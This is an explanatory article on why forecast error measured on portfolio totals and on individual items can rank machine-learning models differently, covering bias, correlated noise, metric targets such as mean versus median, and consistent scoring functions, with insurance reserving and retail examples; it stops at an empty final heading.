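# Forecast error on totals and on individual items: why they can rank machine-learning models differently, and how to choose metrics for each

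## What is the difference between an error on the total and an error on the items?

A forecast error is the difference between a predicted value and the value that later occurs. Many organisations forecast hundreds or thousands of items. An insurer estimates what each open claim will still cost, and a shop estimates how many units of each product it will sell next month. They can measure the error on the total, which is the difference between the sum of the forecasts and the true sum, or the error on the items, which is how far off the individual forecasts typically are. These measures can favour different models. For example, one machine-learning model may come closest on the sum of all claims while another predicts the individual claims better.

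An insurer's reserve is the money it sets aside for the unpaid part of its claims. For a long time, most reserving models used grouped payments and produced only totals. In *On the use of case estimate and transactional payment data*, Avanzi, Lambrianidis and colleagues (2026) describe a shift towards models, including neural networks, that forecast each claim separately. The insurer then adds up these forecasts to get the reserve, so the same forecasts have to work for both individual claims and the total.

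An *item* is one unit forecast separately, such as a claim, a product or a household. A *portfolio* is the whole collection of items, and the *total* is the sum over all of them or over a stated segment. A *point forecast* is a single number for an outcome, rather than a range or a probability distribution. What counts as an item depends on how finely the forecaster divides the data. *Phorecaster 365* (Kazemzadeh and Naderi, 2026), a design for forecasting pharmaceutical sales, treats each product in each region as an item, so six products and five regions make thirty series to forecast.

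In a small example, four items each have an actual value of 100. Model A forecasts 150, 50, 140 and 60, and Model B forecasts 95 for each item.

### Adding first or measuring first

Suppose someone adds up each model's forecasts and compares the sum with the total of the outcomes, which is 400. Model A's forecasts also add up to 400, so its error is zero. Model B's add up to 380, which is 5% short, so A ranks ahead of B on the total.

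Now suppose the same person takes the same forecasts and measures the error on each item before combining anything. Model A misses by 50, 50, 40 and 40, an average of 45 on items worth 100 each. Model B misses every item by 5, so its average error is one-ninth of Model A's.

The only difference is whether the plus and minus signs are dropped before or after the errors are added. *Error measures*, a chapter of a textbook on demand forecasting, warns about this with two errors, +2 and −2. Dropping the signs before adding gives an error of 4 on the items, while adding first gives an error of 0 on the total.

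The same arithmetic applies when the items are successive months of one product. In the chapter's example, demand alternates between 10 and 12 for ten months. A constant forecast of 11 has an average signed error of zero but misses by 1 every month. A forecast that follows the zigzag but is always 0.5 too low has an average signed error of −0.5 but misses by only 0.5 every month. *Error measures* does not rank the two, arguing that the better forecast depends on which one leads to better plans.

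### The formulas

Here $y_i$ is the actual value of item $i$, $f_i$ is its forecast and $n$ is the number of items. The error of one item is $f_i - y_i$, so a positive error means that the forecast was too high. Kazemzadeh and Naderi also use this convention, but *Automobile demand forecasting* (2025) uses the opposite one, in which a positive bias means that the forecast was too low. Comparing signed figures from different sources therefore requires checking which convention each one uses.

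**Total error** is the percentage by which the summed forecast lies above or below the summed outcome:

$$\text{total error} = \frac{\sum_i f_i}{\sum_i y_i} - 1$$

Avanzi and colleagues call this the reserve error. *Reinforcement Learning for Micro-Level Claims Reserving* (2026) reports the ratio of predicted to true outstanding cost without subtracting 1, so a ratio of 0.95 corresponds to a total error of −5%. The **absolute total error** is the total error without its sign, so it gives the size of the error but not its direction.

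**Bias** is the average amount by which the forecasts lie above or below the outcomes, in the units of the items:

$$\text{bias} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (f_i - y_i)$$

Bias is calculated as an average over items, but it measures error on the total, because dividing it by the average outcome gives the total error. Strictly, bias is a tendency to err in one direction that does not shrink as more items are added. The average error computed from any one portfolio combines that tendency with chance.

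**Mean absolute error (MAE)** is the average size of a miss on one item, and **root mean squared error (RMSE)** is a similar average in which large misses count for more:

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \lvert f_i - y_i \rvert \qquad \text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (f_i - y_i)^2}$$

The RMSE and the MAE are both in the units of the items, whether dollars or packs. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) point out in *Performance metrics in machine learning* that the RMSE is never smaller than the MAE for the same set of errors. The two are equal when all the errors are the same size, as they are for model B.

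**Mean absolute percentage error (MAPE)** is the average miss where each miss is a percentage of its own item's outcome. **Weighted absolute percentage error (WAPE)** is the sum of all the misses as a percentage of the sum of all the outcomes:

$$\text{MAPE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{\lvert f_i - y_i \rvert}{y_i} \qquad \text{WAPE} = \frac{\sum_i \lvert f_i - y_i \rvert}{\sum_i y_i}$$

In the example they are equal only because all four outcomes are equal; they can differ widely when a portfolio contains both small and large items. WAPE is an item error, though it is easy to mistake for an error on the total because the two have the same denominator. *FARE* (2026), a paper on retail forecasting, shows that the MAE equals the WAPE multiplied by mean sales. The WAPE's numerator drops the signs of the misses before adding them, whereas misses with opposite signs offset each other in the total,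 so the absolute total error can never exceed the WAPE.

The remaining pair uses logarithms. **Mean absolute logarithmic error (MALE)** is the average distance between forecast and outcome measured as a ratio, so that a forecast of double the outcome and a forecast of half the outcome score the same. **Mean squared logarithmic error (MSLE)** averages the squares of those distances and so gives extra weight to forecasts that are out by a large factor:

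$$\text{MALE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \left\lvert \ln\frac{f_i}{y_i} \right\rvert \qquad \text{MSLE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \left( \ln\frac{f_i}{y_i} \right)^2$$

Avanzi and colleagues apply both to the unpaid part of each claim, and they read the MALE as an approximate average error rate. The approximation is close for model B, which has a MALE of 0.051 and percentage errors of 5%. It is looser for model A, which has a MALE of 0.49 and an average percentage error of 45%. Raising $e$ to the power of the MALE gives the factor by which forecasts are typically off, which is easier to interpret. This factor is about 1.6 for A and about 1.05 for B.

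| Metric | What it measures | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total error | total | 0% | −5% |
| Absolute total error | total | 0% | 5% |
| Bias | total, per item | 0 | −5 |
| MAE | items | 45 | 5 |
| RMSE | items | 45.3 | 5 |
| MAPE | items | 45% | 5% |
| WAPE | items | 45% | 5% |
| MALE | items | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| MSLE | items | 0.25 | 0.003 |

Some of these formulas fail on ordinary data. If an item's outcome is zero, its percentage error is infinite, or undefined if the forecast was also zero, and so is the MAPE. Products that sell nothing in a given week are common enough for this to matter. The WAPE can still be calculated as long as at least one item has a positive outcome. Logarithmic errors require both the forecast and the outcome to be above zero, but models don't always produce positive forecasts. For example, a neural network can predict that a claim will cost less than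 the insurer has already paid on it. Avanzi and colleagues score any forecast below one dollar as one dollar, which still penalizes these forecasts heavily. They add that this workaround depends on their simulated data, in which insurers never recover money on a claim. Two studies that both report a MALE may therefore have used different rules for zero and negative values.

### One name for different figures

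"Absolute percentage error" can mean the error on the total or the average error on the items. When Avanzi and colleagues compare models by absolute reserve error, they use the absolute percentage error of a single number, the total. *Deep Learning vs. Statistical Models for Multi-Horizon Price Forecasting of Second-Hand Electronics* (2026) defines the MAPE as the average of the absolute percentage errors of the individual forecasts. For model A, the phrase could mean 0% or 45%. A reader who sees only "an absolute percentage error of 5%" cannot tell which kind of error it is.

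"Aggregate error" is also ambiguous. To an actuary it suggests the error on the total, but in *SolarBench* (Nie, Campbell and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for short-term forecasts of sunlight, it means an average over many single forecasts. Root mean squared error (RMSE) is also used for both totals and items, sometimes in the same paper. *From Chain-Ladder to Individual Claims Reserving* (Richman and Wüthrich, 2026) gives a root mean squared error of prediction of 1,663 for an accident insurance portfolio, which is an estimate of how far the whole reserve, 23,064, is likely to miss. It also reports an RMSE of about 8.2 on the individual claims from the latest accident year. These two numbers should not be compared, even though their names are nearly the same.

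Errors on totals can also be averaged. Avanzi and colleagues simulate fifty portfolios, compute one reserve error for each, and report the mean. That mean is still an error on totals because the errors on individual claims do not enter it separately.

A total also needs a stated scope, because the error can depend on which items are added together. *Reinforcement Learning for Micro-Level Claims Reserving* computes its ratio at a level chosen beforehand, which may be all the claims in the test data or only those from one accident period. If model A's first and third items form one segment and its second and fourth form another, the segment totals are 290 and 110 against a true 200 each, so the errors are +45% and −45%. If the first item is instead grouped with the second and the third with the fourth, both segments have zero error. Model B's segment totals are 5% low however the items are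 grouped.

Averaging percentage errors already calculated for segments or products raises a related problem. Kazemzadeh and Naderi point out that an average of the WAPEs of separate series is not the WAPE of the pooled data, because the average gives a minor product the same weight as a major one. Baygin and colleagues show how large such a gap can be with a constructed example from classification, where a model labels cases instead of forecasting amounts. The example has 700 segments of recordings from ten participants. Accuracy is 0.857 when all the segments are pooled and 0.691 when it is averaged across participants, because a few participants with many segments dominate the pool. They advise stating the unit of evaluation and whether the result is pooled or averaged, which also applies directly to forecasts.

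### Who needs which figure

A finance director setting an insurer's reserve needs the total. Regulators in Australia and Europe require insurers to forecast their outstanding claims, and the estimate is also used for pricing and capital management. For these purposes, overestimating one claim by 50 does no harm if another is underestimated by 50. With model A, the director would set aside exactly the 400 that the four claims eventually cost, while model B would leave the reserve 20 short. *Reinforcement Learning for Micro-Level Claims Reserving* therefore uses the ratio on the total as its primary metric and the RMSE to assess how a model does on individual claims, given its performance on the total.

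A claims handler works on one claim at a time. Insurers commonly keep a case estimate for each claim, which is the handler's running estimate of its remaining cost. In the liability insurance data that Richman and Wüthrich use, the handler's prediction of each claim's final cost changes whenever new information arrives. To help with this work, a model has to be accurate on individual claims. Model A predicts 150 for one claim and 50 for the next when both will cost 100, and its correct total doesn't help the handler with either. Model B is far more useful because its prediction for each claim is only slightly low.

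The stock planner has the same problem. If the four items are products, a planner who orders from model A's forecasts ends the month with 50 unsold units of one product and out of stock of another, even though the total order was the right size. Kazemzadeh and Naderi design their system for planners who review forecasts by product and region. It includes a queue that brings up the cases most in need of attention, portfolio summaries that show how widespread a problem is, and alerts for individual segments that show where it is.

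## Why can a model win on the total and lose on the items?

In the four-item example, model A's misses cancelled exactly. In a real portfolio, misses usually cancel only partly. How much they cancel depends on the number of items, whether the forecasts are consistently too high or too low, and whether the misses tend to go in the same direction at the same time.

### From item errors to the error on the total

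The error of each item splits into a constant part and a varying part:

$$f_i - y_i = b + u_i$$

Here $b$ is the bias, which for now is the same for every item, and $u_i$ is noise, which differs between items and averages zero. The standard deviation $s$ measures the typical size of the noise. Some of the noise comes from the outcomes, which no model can predict exactly, and some from the model's errors on particular items. The correlation $r$ measures how closely the noise in any two items moves together. It is zero when the noise in one item doesn't help predict the noise in another.

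Squaring one item's error gives $b^2 + 2bu_i + u_i^2$. The middle term averages zero, which leaves

$$\text{item mean squared error} = b^2 + s^2$$

For the total, the errors have to be added before squaring. Their sum is $nb + \sum_i u_i$. Squaring the sum of the noise produces $n$ squares, which average $s^2$ each, and $n(n-1)$ products of two different items' noise, which average $rs^2$ each. The result is

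$$\text{expected squared error of the total} = n^2b^2 + ns^2\big(1 + (n-1)r\big)$$

Dividing by $n^2$ turns this into an error per item, which makes the effect of a growing portfolio easier to see:

$$b^2 + \frac{s^2}{n} + \frac{n-1}{n}\,rs^2$$

The bias term $b^2$ stays the same however many items there are. The independent noise, $s^2/n$, shrinks towards zero as items are added, because misses in opposite directions offset each other. The shared noise in the last term does not shrink, and it approaches $rs^2$ as the number of items grows.

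The item formula contains neither $n$ nor $r$, and it gives squared bias and noise variance equal weight. For the total of 10,000 items with independent noise, squared bias counts 10,000 times as much as noise variance.

Insurance pricing depends on this cancellation. Hardly any policy costs exactly its expected amount in a given year, but an insurer can still charge that amount because the individual departures cancel in a large portfolio (Denuit, Michaelides and Trufin, 2026, *Balance and Fairness through Multicalibration in Nonlife Insurance Pricing*). The same cancellation occurs in forest maps. *From pixels to parcels* (2024) recalculated tree biomass 1,000 times on resampled data. Predictions for a single tree varied by 35% on average, while those for a whole plot of trees varied by 7%.

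### A portfolio of 10,000 items

Suppose the portfolio grows to 10,000 items with an average outcome of 100, so the total is 1,000,000. Model A still has no bias, and its noise has a standard deviation of 50. Model B's forecasts are 2 too low on average, and its noise has a standard deviation of 40. For now, each model's errors are independent, so $r = 0$.

Model B is better on the items. Its RMSE is $\sqrt{2^2 + 40^2}$, or about 40, against 50 for A.

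Model A is better on the total. Its noise adds up to $\sqrt{10{,}000} \times 50 = 5{,}000$, which is 0.5% of the total. B's noise adds up to only 4,000, but its bias adds up to 20,000, and together they give a typical error of about 20,400, or 2.0%. The bias makes up 0.25% of B's mean squared error on items but 96% of its expected squared error on the total.

B would win at both levels in a portfolio of fewer than 225 items, because its smaller noise would outweigh its bias. The two models tie on the total when $2{,}500n = 4n^2 + 1{,}600n$, which gives $n = 225$, and A wins on the total above that size. The threshold is sensitive to the size of the bias. If B were only 1 too low, it would lead on totals up to 900 items. Removing B's bias without adding noise would reduce its error on the total to 0.4%, and B would then beat A at both levels.

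Bias of this kind is common in machine-learning models. *One-Shot Individual Claims Reserving* (2026) points out that a linear regression fitted by least squares reproduces the total of its training data, whereas neural networks trained in the usual way, by stochastic gradient descent, do not. *Autocalibration and Tweedie-dominance for Insurance Pricing with Machine Learning* (Charpentier, Denuit and Trufin, 2021) reports that neural networks and boosted trees, which add together many small decision trees, generally underestimate total claims significantly, even on their own training data. A metric that favours a forecast other than the mean can also cause bias.

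Bias also affects counts. Suppose 1,000 out of 10,000 fields grow maize and a classifier correctly labels 95% of the maize fields and 95% of the others. It misses 50 maize fields and wrongly counts 450 others as maize, so it reports 1,400 maize fields, which is 40% too many. With a million fields and the same share of maize, the count would still be 40% too high. *A Bayesian Approach for Accurate Classification-Based Aggregates* (2019) shows that, in general, the bias as a share of all items does not depend on their number and disappears only if the classifier makes no mistakes or its two kinds of mistake cancel out.

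A large sample can make such a count look more trustworthy than it is. *Regression coefficient estimation from remote sensing maps* (2024) added bias to a map of 100,000 points on which the true share of maize was 35%. Counting points gave narrow confidence intervals because there were so many points, but the intervals moved away from 35% as the bias grew. According to *From Machine Learning to Large-Scale EO products* (Sialelli, Young and colleagues, 2026), a guide to making maps from satellite data, land-cover specialists now advise against counting pixels for this reason. They instead estimate areas from a random sample of checked locations.

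### When the misses go in the same direction

Model A's small error on the total depends on its errors being independent. Suppose A uses one estimate of inflation in all its forecasts. If that estimate is too high, it raises every forecast, and the errors become correlated.

A correlation of 0.01 would be invisible in a plot of one item's errors against another's. But with 10,000 items, it raises the factor $1 + (n-1)r$ from 1 to about 101, and A's typical error on the total from 0.5% to 5.0%. A no longer beats B on the total, even though its item RMSE is still exactly 50.

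We can picture the correlation as one common error that shifts all the forecasts together. Its typical size is $\sqrt{r} \times s = 0.1 \times 50 = 5$. On items worth 100 each, that is an error of 5%, and adding more items cannot reduce it.

| Number of items | Model A, independent errors | Model B, independent errors | Model A, correlation 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 40% | 50% |
| 100 | 5.0% | 4.5% | 7.1% |
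| 225 | 3.3% | 3.3% | 6.0% |
| 1,000 | 1.6% | 2.4% | 5.2% |
| 10,000 | 0.5% | 2.0% | 5.0% |

*Typical error on the total, as a percentage of the total.*

An unbiased model doesn't automatically win on totals, because its errors may be correlated across items. At 10,000 items, a correlation of only 0.0016 among A's errors would raise its error on the total to B's. If each model's errors had a correlation of 0.01 across items, B would win on the total as well, with an error of 4.5% against 5.0% for A, because its item forecasts are less noisy.

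Shared noise and bias have the same effect on any single total but differ over time. A bias of −2 recurs every year, while an inflation estimate may be too high one year and too low the next. The shared error from that estimate would then average out over many years, but not over many items in the same year.

Negatively correlated errors cancel more than independent errors do. Negative correlation can arise when a planner divides a fixed overall forecast among products, because any excess given to one product is taken from another's share. Model A's four misses in the earlier example were an extreme case of this cancellation. If four errors always add up to zero, their average correlation is −1/3, and the factor $1 + (n-1)r$ is zero.

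Electricity data show where cancellation stops. Sevlian and Rajagopal (2014), in *A Scaling Law for Short Term Load Forecasting*, used a year of hourly readings from more than 180,000 households in California. They drew random groups of between one and 100,000 households, forecast each group's consumption an hour ahead, and divided the RMSE over time by the group's average consumption. They expected this relative error $E$ to depend on the group's average consumption $W$ in kilowatt-hours roughly as

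$$E = \sqrt{\frac{\alpha_0}{W} + \alpha_1}$$

This has the same form as the formula for the total. The $\alpha_0$ term is independent noise, which fades as the group grows. The $\alpha_1$ term combines bias and shared noise, which remain. To fit the data more closely, they also let the exponent of $W$ differ slightly from 1. With their simplest model, the error fell steadily as the group grew to about 2,200 kilowatt-hours, or roughly 2,000 average homes, then levelled off near 2.1%.

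The levelling-off shows that bias, shared noise or both were present, but Sevlian and Rajagopal could not tell which from the curve. They also forecast each group's combined consumption directly instead of adding up household forecasts. Their curve therefore supports the arithmetic of how errors cancel, but it does not show how accurate a sum of household forecasts would be.

The floor was much higher for forecasts further ahead. With one of the other models, it rose from 1.3% one hour ahead to 10.9% four hours ahead. Unforeseen weather plausibly contributes, since it changes consumption in many homes at once.

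Satellite maps have the same problem, with neighbouring pixels in place of households. If a model overestimates the biomass in one pixel, it probably overestimates it in the next one too, because the same gaps in the training data and faults in the images affect both. Sialelli and colleagues warn that these shared errors make a regional total much less certain than the usual $1/\sqrt{n}$ calculation suggests. They cite estimates for land parcels in New York State. For most parcels, the largest source of uncertainty was residual error, much of it shared between neighbouring locations.

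One way to handle this is to estimate the two kinds of noise separately. *TOPIQ* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) does this for the errors caused by compressing large scientific datasets. It divides the variance of the error into a part specific to each pixel and a part common to a whole block of pixels, to predict the error of a regional average without assuming that all the errors cancel.

The correlation can be far higher than 0.01. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) studied averaging several language models' estimates of the same quantity. The models' errors, measured on a logarithmic scale, had a correlation between 0.70 and 0.95. At 0.70, the average of any number of estimates has at least 84% of the standard deviation of a single estimate, and it keeps any bias the estimates share. Errors in forecasts for different claims or products should usually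 be less correlated, because the outcomes are more varied, but even a very small correlation can make the total of a large portfolio inaccurate.

### Why the item score can barely move

A model's forecast of the total can improve greatly while its score on individual items hardly changes. Suppose outcomes average 100 but vary so much that even a perfect model would have an RMSE of 100. Variation this large is normal in insurance, where most policies have no claim in a year and a few have very expensive ones.

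If a model has a bias of 5, its item RMSE is $\sqrt{100^2 + 5^2} = 100.12$. Cutting the bias to 1 lowers the RMSE to 100.005, or about 0.1%. The same change cuts the bias of the total from 5% to 1%. With 10,000 items and independent noise, the typical error on the total, including noise, falls from 5.1% to 1.4%.

The two versions would probably seem tied on item RMSE. The bias contributes only 25 to a mean squared error of 10,025, so removing it entirely would barely improve the score. Noise makes the bias hard to see in the item errors, but most of that noise cancels in the total.

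Richman and Wüthrich's accident insurance data show a similar contrast. They compared a neural network for individual claims with the chain ladder, the standard reserving method, which projects past payments forward with average growth factors. For claims from the latest accident year, the chain ladder's total was 6.9% too low and the network's was 3.6% too low. The network almost halved the error on the total but reduced the RMSE on individual claims by less than 1%, from 8.240 to 8.177. Richman and Wüthrich attribute the small reduction to randomness in the claims that the available information cannot explain.

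A rough calculation supports them. The data contain 66,639 claims over five accident years, so the latest year has about 13,000 if the years are of similar size. The chain ladder's shortfall of 1,046 is then about 0.08 per claim, while the typical error on a single claim is more than 8. Adding 0.08 to every forecast would have removed the shortfall but lowered the item RMSE by less than 0.01%. Even the small gain on items must therefore have come mainly from distinguishing better between claims, rather than from correcting the total. These errors come from a single portfolio, so chance may explain part of the difference between the two totals.

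The electricity study found the same pattern across five forecasting models. In the fitted curves, the models' errors for a single home were almost identical, at between 53% and 56%. As groups grew very large, each model's error levelled off at a floor of between 1.2% and 2.1%, so the weakest model's floor was nearly twice the best one's. Sevlian and Rajagopal conclude that random noise obscures most of the differences between models at small scale, and they suggest comparing models by their floors. That is good advice for someone who needs the total, but a company that has to predict individual homes would learn little from the floor.

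### Errors that cancel between segments

So far every item has had the same bias. In practice, a model may be too low on one kind of item and too high on another. If $b_i$ is the bias on item $i$, the bias of the total depends on the average of the $b_i$, so opposite biases cancel. They still increase the item mean squared error, which depends on the average of the $b_i^2$.

A hypothetical shop has 5,000 new products and 5,000 old ones, and each product sells 100 units on average. The shop's model forecasts 10 units too few for each new product and 10 too many for each old one. These errors cancel out, so the total has no bias.

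The next year the shop has 7,000 new products and 3,000 old ones. The model has not changed, but its forecasts are now 70,000 units too low on new products and 30,000 too high on old ones. Its total forecast is 40,000 units, or 4%, too low.

The item score would have given little warning. If the noise has a standard deviation of 50, the item RMSE is 51 in both years, compared with 50 for a model without these biases. Separate totals for new and old products would have shown the problem in the first year, because one was 10% too low and the other 10% too high.

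When errors cancel this way in insurance pricing, overcharged customers pay for undercharged ones. Denuit and colleagues describe the gap between a customer's premium and the expected cost as a transfer between groups of customers. They add that avoiding these transfers helps prevent adverse selection, in which an insurer attracts the customers it undercharges and loses those it overcharges. As overcharged customers leave, the insurer loses the surplus that covered the undercharged ones, so the errors may no longer cancel in the total.

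Charpentier and colleagues note that an insurer can easily force a model's forecasts to add up to the observed total, but that sub-portfolios may still be out of balance. Accident years can also have opposite errors. For example, the forecasts from Richman and Wüthrich's network were too high for two years and too low for two others.

Wei, Natesan Ramamurthy and Varshney (2017), in *Distribution-Preserving k-Anonymity*, measured the effect of a change in the mix of customers. They imagined a national US health insurer predicting the costs of customers in new areas of California. They fitted a regression to about half of some 15,000 survey records and used the other half, reweighted to match each area's population, as the new customers. The regression adds up separate effects for age, sex, education and income, so it cannot fit every combination of them. Its predictions will be too high for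 some kinds of people and too low for others, and those errors may not cancel out in a population with a different mix.

In one area, the regression's predicted average cost was 6.0% too high. Wei and colleagues refitted it with more weight on people who resembled the area's population, and the bias fell to 0.3%. But $R^2$, the share of the variation in individual costs that a model explains, fell from 0.0233 to 0.0230, so the weighted version was far better on the average but very slightly worse on individuals. Weighting brought the bias closer to zero and lowered $R^2$ in 14 of the 18 areas they tested. $R^2$ probably fell because weighting makes the regression depend more heavily on fewer people, which adds noise to its predictions. Wei and colleagues treat the bias as more important for an insurer deciding whether to enter a market, because the noise largely averages out over a large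 group of customers.

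## What quantity does each metric reward a model for forecasting?

Even a forecaster who understands the items perfectly can miss the total badly if the metric favours a forecast other than the mean. Suppose a certain kind of claim costs 10, 20, 30, 40 or 400, all equally likely, and nothing known in advance shows which it will be. The forecaster knows these probabilities but has to give a single number for each claim. The best number depends on the metric:

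| Metric | Best forecast per claim | What it is | Forecast total for 1,000 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMSE | 100 | mean | 100,000 |
| MAE, WAPE, MALE | 30 | median | 30,000 |
| MSLE | 39.5 | geometric mean | 39,500 |
| MAPE | 20 | median after weighting each outcome by 1/y | 20,000 |

A thousand of these claims should cost about 100,000 in total. An insurer that set its reserve by summing the forecasts that minimise the expected MAPE would hold only a fifth of that.

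The *target* of a metric is the feature of an outcome's probability distribution that minimises the metric's expected value when used as the forecast. Squared error has the mean as its target, and absolute error has the median. Two models can therefore estimate the same probability distribution for each item and still rank differently on totals than on items, because one forecasts means and the other medians.

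### Squared error and the mean

Let $Y$ be the uncertain outcome, $m$ its mean and $x$ the forecast. Writing $x - Y$ as $(x - m) + (m - Y)$ and squaring gives a product term that averages zero, which leaves

$$\mathbb{E}(x - Y)^2 = (x - m)^2 + \operatorname{Var}(Y)$$

The forecaster cannot change the variance, so the best choice is $x = m$. Tyralis and Papacharalampous (2025) give essentially this proof in *Variable transformations in consistent loss functions*. The RMSE has the same target, because taking the square root of the average does not change which forecast scores lowest.

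In the example, the variance is 22,600, so forecasting the mean gives an RMSE of about 150. Forecasting 30 instead makes the total 70% too low, but it adds only $70^2 = 4{,}900$ to the mean squared error, which raises the RMSE by 10% to about 166.

### Absolute error and the median

Raising a forecast slightly brings it closer to every outcome above it and takes it further from every outcome below it. If the forecast rises by a small amount $d$, the expected absolute error changes by

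$$d \times \big(P(Y \le x) - P(Y > x)\big)$$

This change is negative as long as less than half of the probability lies at or below the forecast. Raising the forecast therefore reduces the error until the forecast reaches the median, and raising it further increases the error. In the example, going from 29 to 30 brings the forecast closer to three of the five outcomes, while going from 30 to 31 brings it closer to only two.

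Whether a forecast minimises the MAE depends on how many outcomes lie on each side of it, not on how far away they are. If the most expensive claim cost 4,000 instead of 400, the mean would rise from 100 to 820 but the median would still be 30. The insurer would have to pay the full 4,000, but the forecast that minimises the MAE would not change.

The WAPE has the same target as the MAE, the median, because the two differ only by a factor that is the same for every model tested on the same data. The MALE also has the median as its target, because it is an absolute error between logarithms, and taking logarithms keeps outcomes in the same order, so the same outcome remains the median.

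### Logarithmic and percentage errors

The MSLE is a squared error between logarithms, so the best forecast of the logarithm is the mean logarithm. Converting it back to the original units gives the geometric mean:

$$x = e^{\mathbb{E}[\ln Y]}$$

For five equally likely outcomes, this is the fifth root of their product. Taking logarithms reduces the influence of the largest outcomes, so the result here is 39.5 rather than 100. Tyralis and Papacharalampous derive a general class of targets that includes this one, which they call *g*-transformed expectations, where *g* is the function applied to both the forecast and the outcome before scoring.

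The same effect occurs in models trained on the logarithm of sales or costs. *Transformations and adjustments*, a section of a forecasting textbook, explains that converting such a forecast back to the original units usually gives the median, assuming the forecast distribution is symmetric on the logarithmic scale. The conversion can be corrected to give the mean, but a modeller who doesn't know about the problem will produce totals that are too low.

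The forecast that minimizes the average absolute percentage error is a weighted median, in which each outcome $y$ has weight $1/y$. The weights differ because raising a forecast by 1 changes the error by 10 percentage points if the claim costs 10, but by only 0.25 points if it costs 400. The five outcomes have weights of 0.1, 0.05, 0.033, 0.025 and 0.0025, which add up to about 0.211. The outcome of 10 has slightly less than half of the total weight, and adding the outcome of 20 takes the sum past half, so the best forecast is 20.

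*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2010) proves that multiplying a metric's penalty by a weight that depends on the outcome keeps the target the same feature, such as the mean or median, but of a distribution reweighted by the same factor. The absolute percentage error divides the absolute error by the outcome $y$, so its target is the median of the distribution with density proportional to $f(y)/y$, where $f$ is the original density.

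By the same rule, the target of the squared percentage error is $\mathbb{E}[1/Y] \,/\, \mathbb{E}[1/Y^2]$ rather than the mean. In the example, this is about 14.8, even lower than the target of the absolute percentage error.

### Consistent scoring functions

A *scoring function* $S(x, y)$ is the penalty for forecasting $x$ when the outcome is $y$. It is *consistent* for a feature of the distribution, such as the mean, if a forecaster who reports that feature has the lowest possible expected penalty. If $t$ is the feature, this means that

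$$\mathbb{E}[S(t, Y)] \le \mathbb{E}[S(x, Y)] \quad \text{for every forecast } x$$

The function is *strictly* consistent if every other forecast has a higher expected penalty. Squared error is strictly consistent for the mean when the outcome has a finite variance. Absolute error is consistent for the median, but not for the mean.

Gneiting concludes that anyone requesting a forecast should either announce the scoring function in advance or name the feature they want and then use a scoring function that is consistent for it. Otherwise, the forecaster has to guess what to forecast. In *Model Comparison and Calibration Assessment*, a guide for Swiss actuaries, Fissler, Lorentzen and Mayer (2023) similarly advise choosing the feature based on the business goal, then choosing the scoring function.

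Some features of a probability distribution have no strictly consistent scoring function. One is conditional value-at-risk, a popular measure in finance of the average loss in the worst few per cent of cases. Gneiting shows that no scoring function rewards a forecaster for reporting it truthfully the way squared error does for the mean.

The mean, on the other hand, has many consistent scoring functions. Take any convex function $\phi$, meaning one that curves upwards, and define

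$$S(x, y) = \phi(y) - \phi(x) - \phi'(x)(y - x)$$

Forecasting $x$ instead of the mean $m$ then raises the expected penalty by $\phi(m) - \phi(x) - \phi'(x)(m - x)$. This is the height of the curve $\phi$ at $m$ above its tangent line at $x$, which is never negative when $\phi$ is convex. Penalties of this form are called *Bregman functions*, and under mild conditions they are the only consistent scoring functions for the mean.

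Choosing $\phi(x) = x^2$ gives squared error. Choosing $\phi(x) = -\ln x$ gives a scoring function called QLIKE:

$$S(x, y) = \frac{y}{x} - \ln\frac{y}{x} - 1$$

According to *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (2026), finance researchers regularly use QLIKE to judge variance forecasts. Like the logarithmic errors, QLIKE depends only on the ratio of outcome to forecast, but it rewards a model for forecasting the mean. A ratio-based metric therefore doesn't have to favour low forecasts. Two metrics that both reward forecasting the mean can still rank imperfect models differently.

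### Why forecasts of means add up

The mean of a sum is the sum of the means:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y_1 + \dots + Y_n] = \mathbb{E}[Y_1] + \dots + \mathbb{E}[Y_n]$$

The mean of a total equals the sum of the item means for any distributions, however strongly the items are correlated. The textbook section on transformations gives the example of adding regional sales forecasts to get a national one, and warns that "medians do not add up, whereas means do".

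The rule also holds however much the model knows about each item. Fissler and colleagues point out that if a model correctly predicts the mean cost of each claim given its characteristics, the average of those predictions estimates the mean cost for the whole portfolio. A model that uses only the claimant's age and one that uses twenty characteristics would both have the right expected total, but the second would do better on individual claims.

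A lognormal outcome shows how much can go wrong with other targets. An outcome is lognormal if its logarithm follows a normal distribution. Suppose each item's outcome has a median of 1 and its logarithm has variance $\sigma^2 = 1$. About two-thirds of outcomes then lie within a factor of 2.7 of the median, but a few are much larger.

The mean of this distribution is $e^{\sigma^2/2} = 1.65$. The percentage-error target is the median of the distribution obtained by dividing the density by $y$. That distribution is also lognormal, but its average logarithm is lower by $\sigma^2$, so its median is $e^{-\sigma^2} = 0.37$. The geometric mean of the original distribution is 1, the same as its median, because the logarithms are symmetric.

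The table shows the expected scores if a forecaster gives every item the same one of these three values:

| Forecast for every item | Error on the expected total | RMSE | MAE | MALE | MAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.65 (mean) | 0% | 2.16 | 1.26 | 0.90 | 197% |
| 1.00 (median) | −39% | 2.26 | 1.13 | 0.80 | 113% |
| 0.37 (percentage-error target) | −78% | 2.51 | 1.32 | 1.17 | 68% |

All three forecasts use the same knowledge of the distribution. Moving from the mean to the median improves the MAE by 11% but leaves the total 39% too low. Moving from the median to 0.37 gives by far the best MAPE but makes every other measure in the table worse. Adding more items would not correct the shortfall, because it comes from a bias in every item's forecast.

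The shortfall grows as the outcomes become more uncertain. The forecast total is $e^{-\sigma^2/2}$ times the correct total if the model forecasts medians, and $e^{-3\sigma^2/2}$ times if it forecasts the values that minimize expected percentage error. These totals are 5% and 14% too low when $\sigma^2$ is 0.1, and 63% and 95% too low when it is 2.

Here $\sigma^2$ measures the uncertainty that remains after the model has used all its information. A portfolio can contain both tiny and enormous claims and still have a small $\sigma^2$ if the model can distinguish them. Better information therefore reduces both the errors and the conflict between the metrics.

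### A simulation in which the wrong forecaster wins

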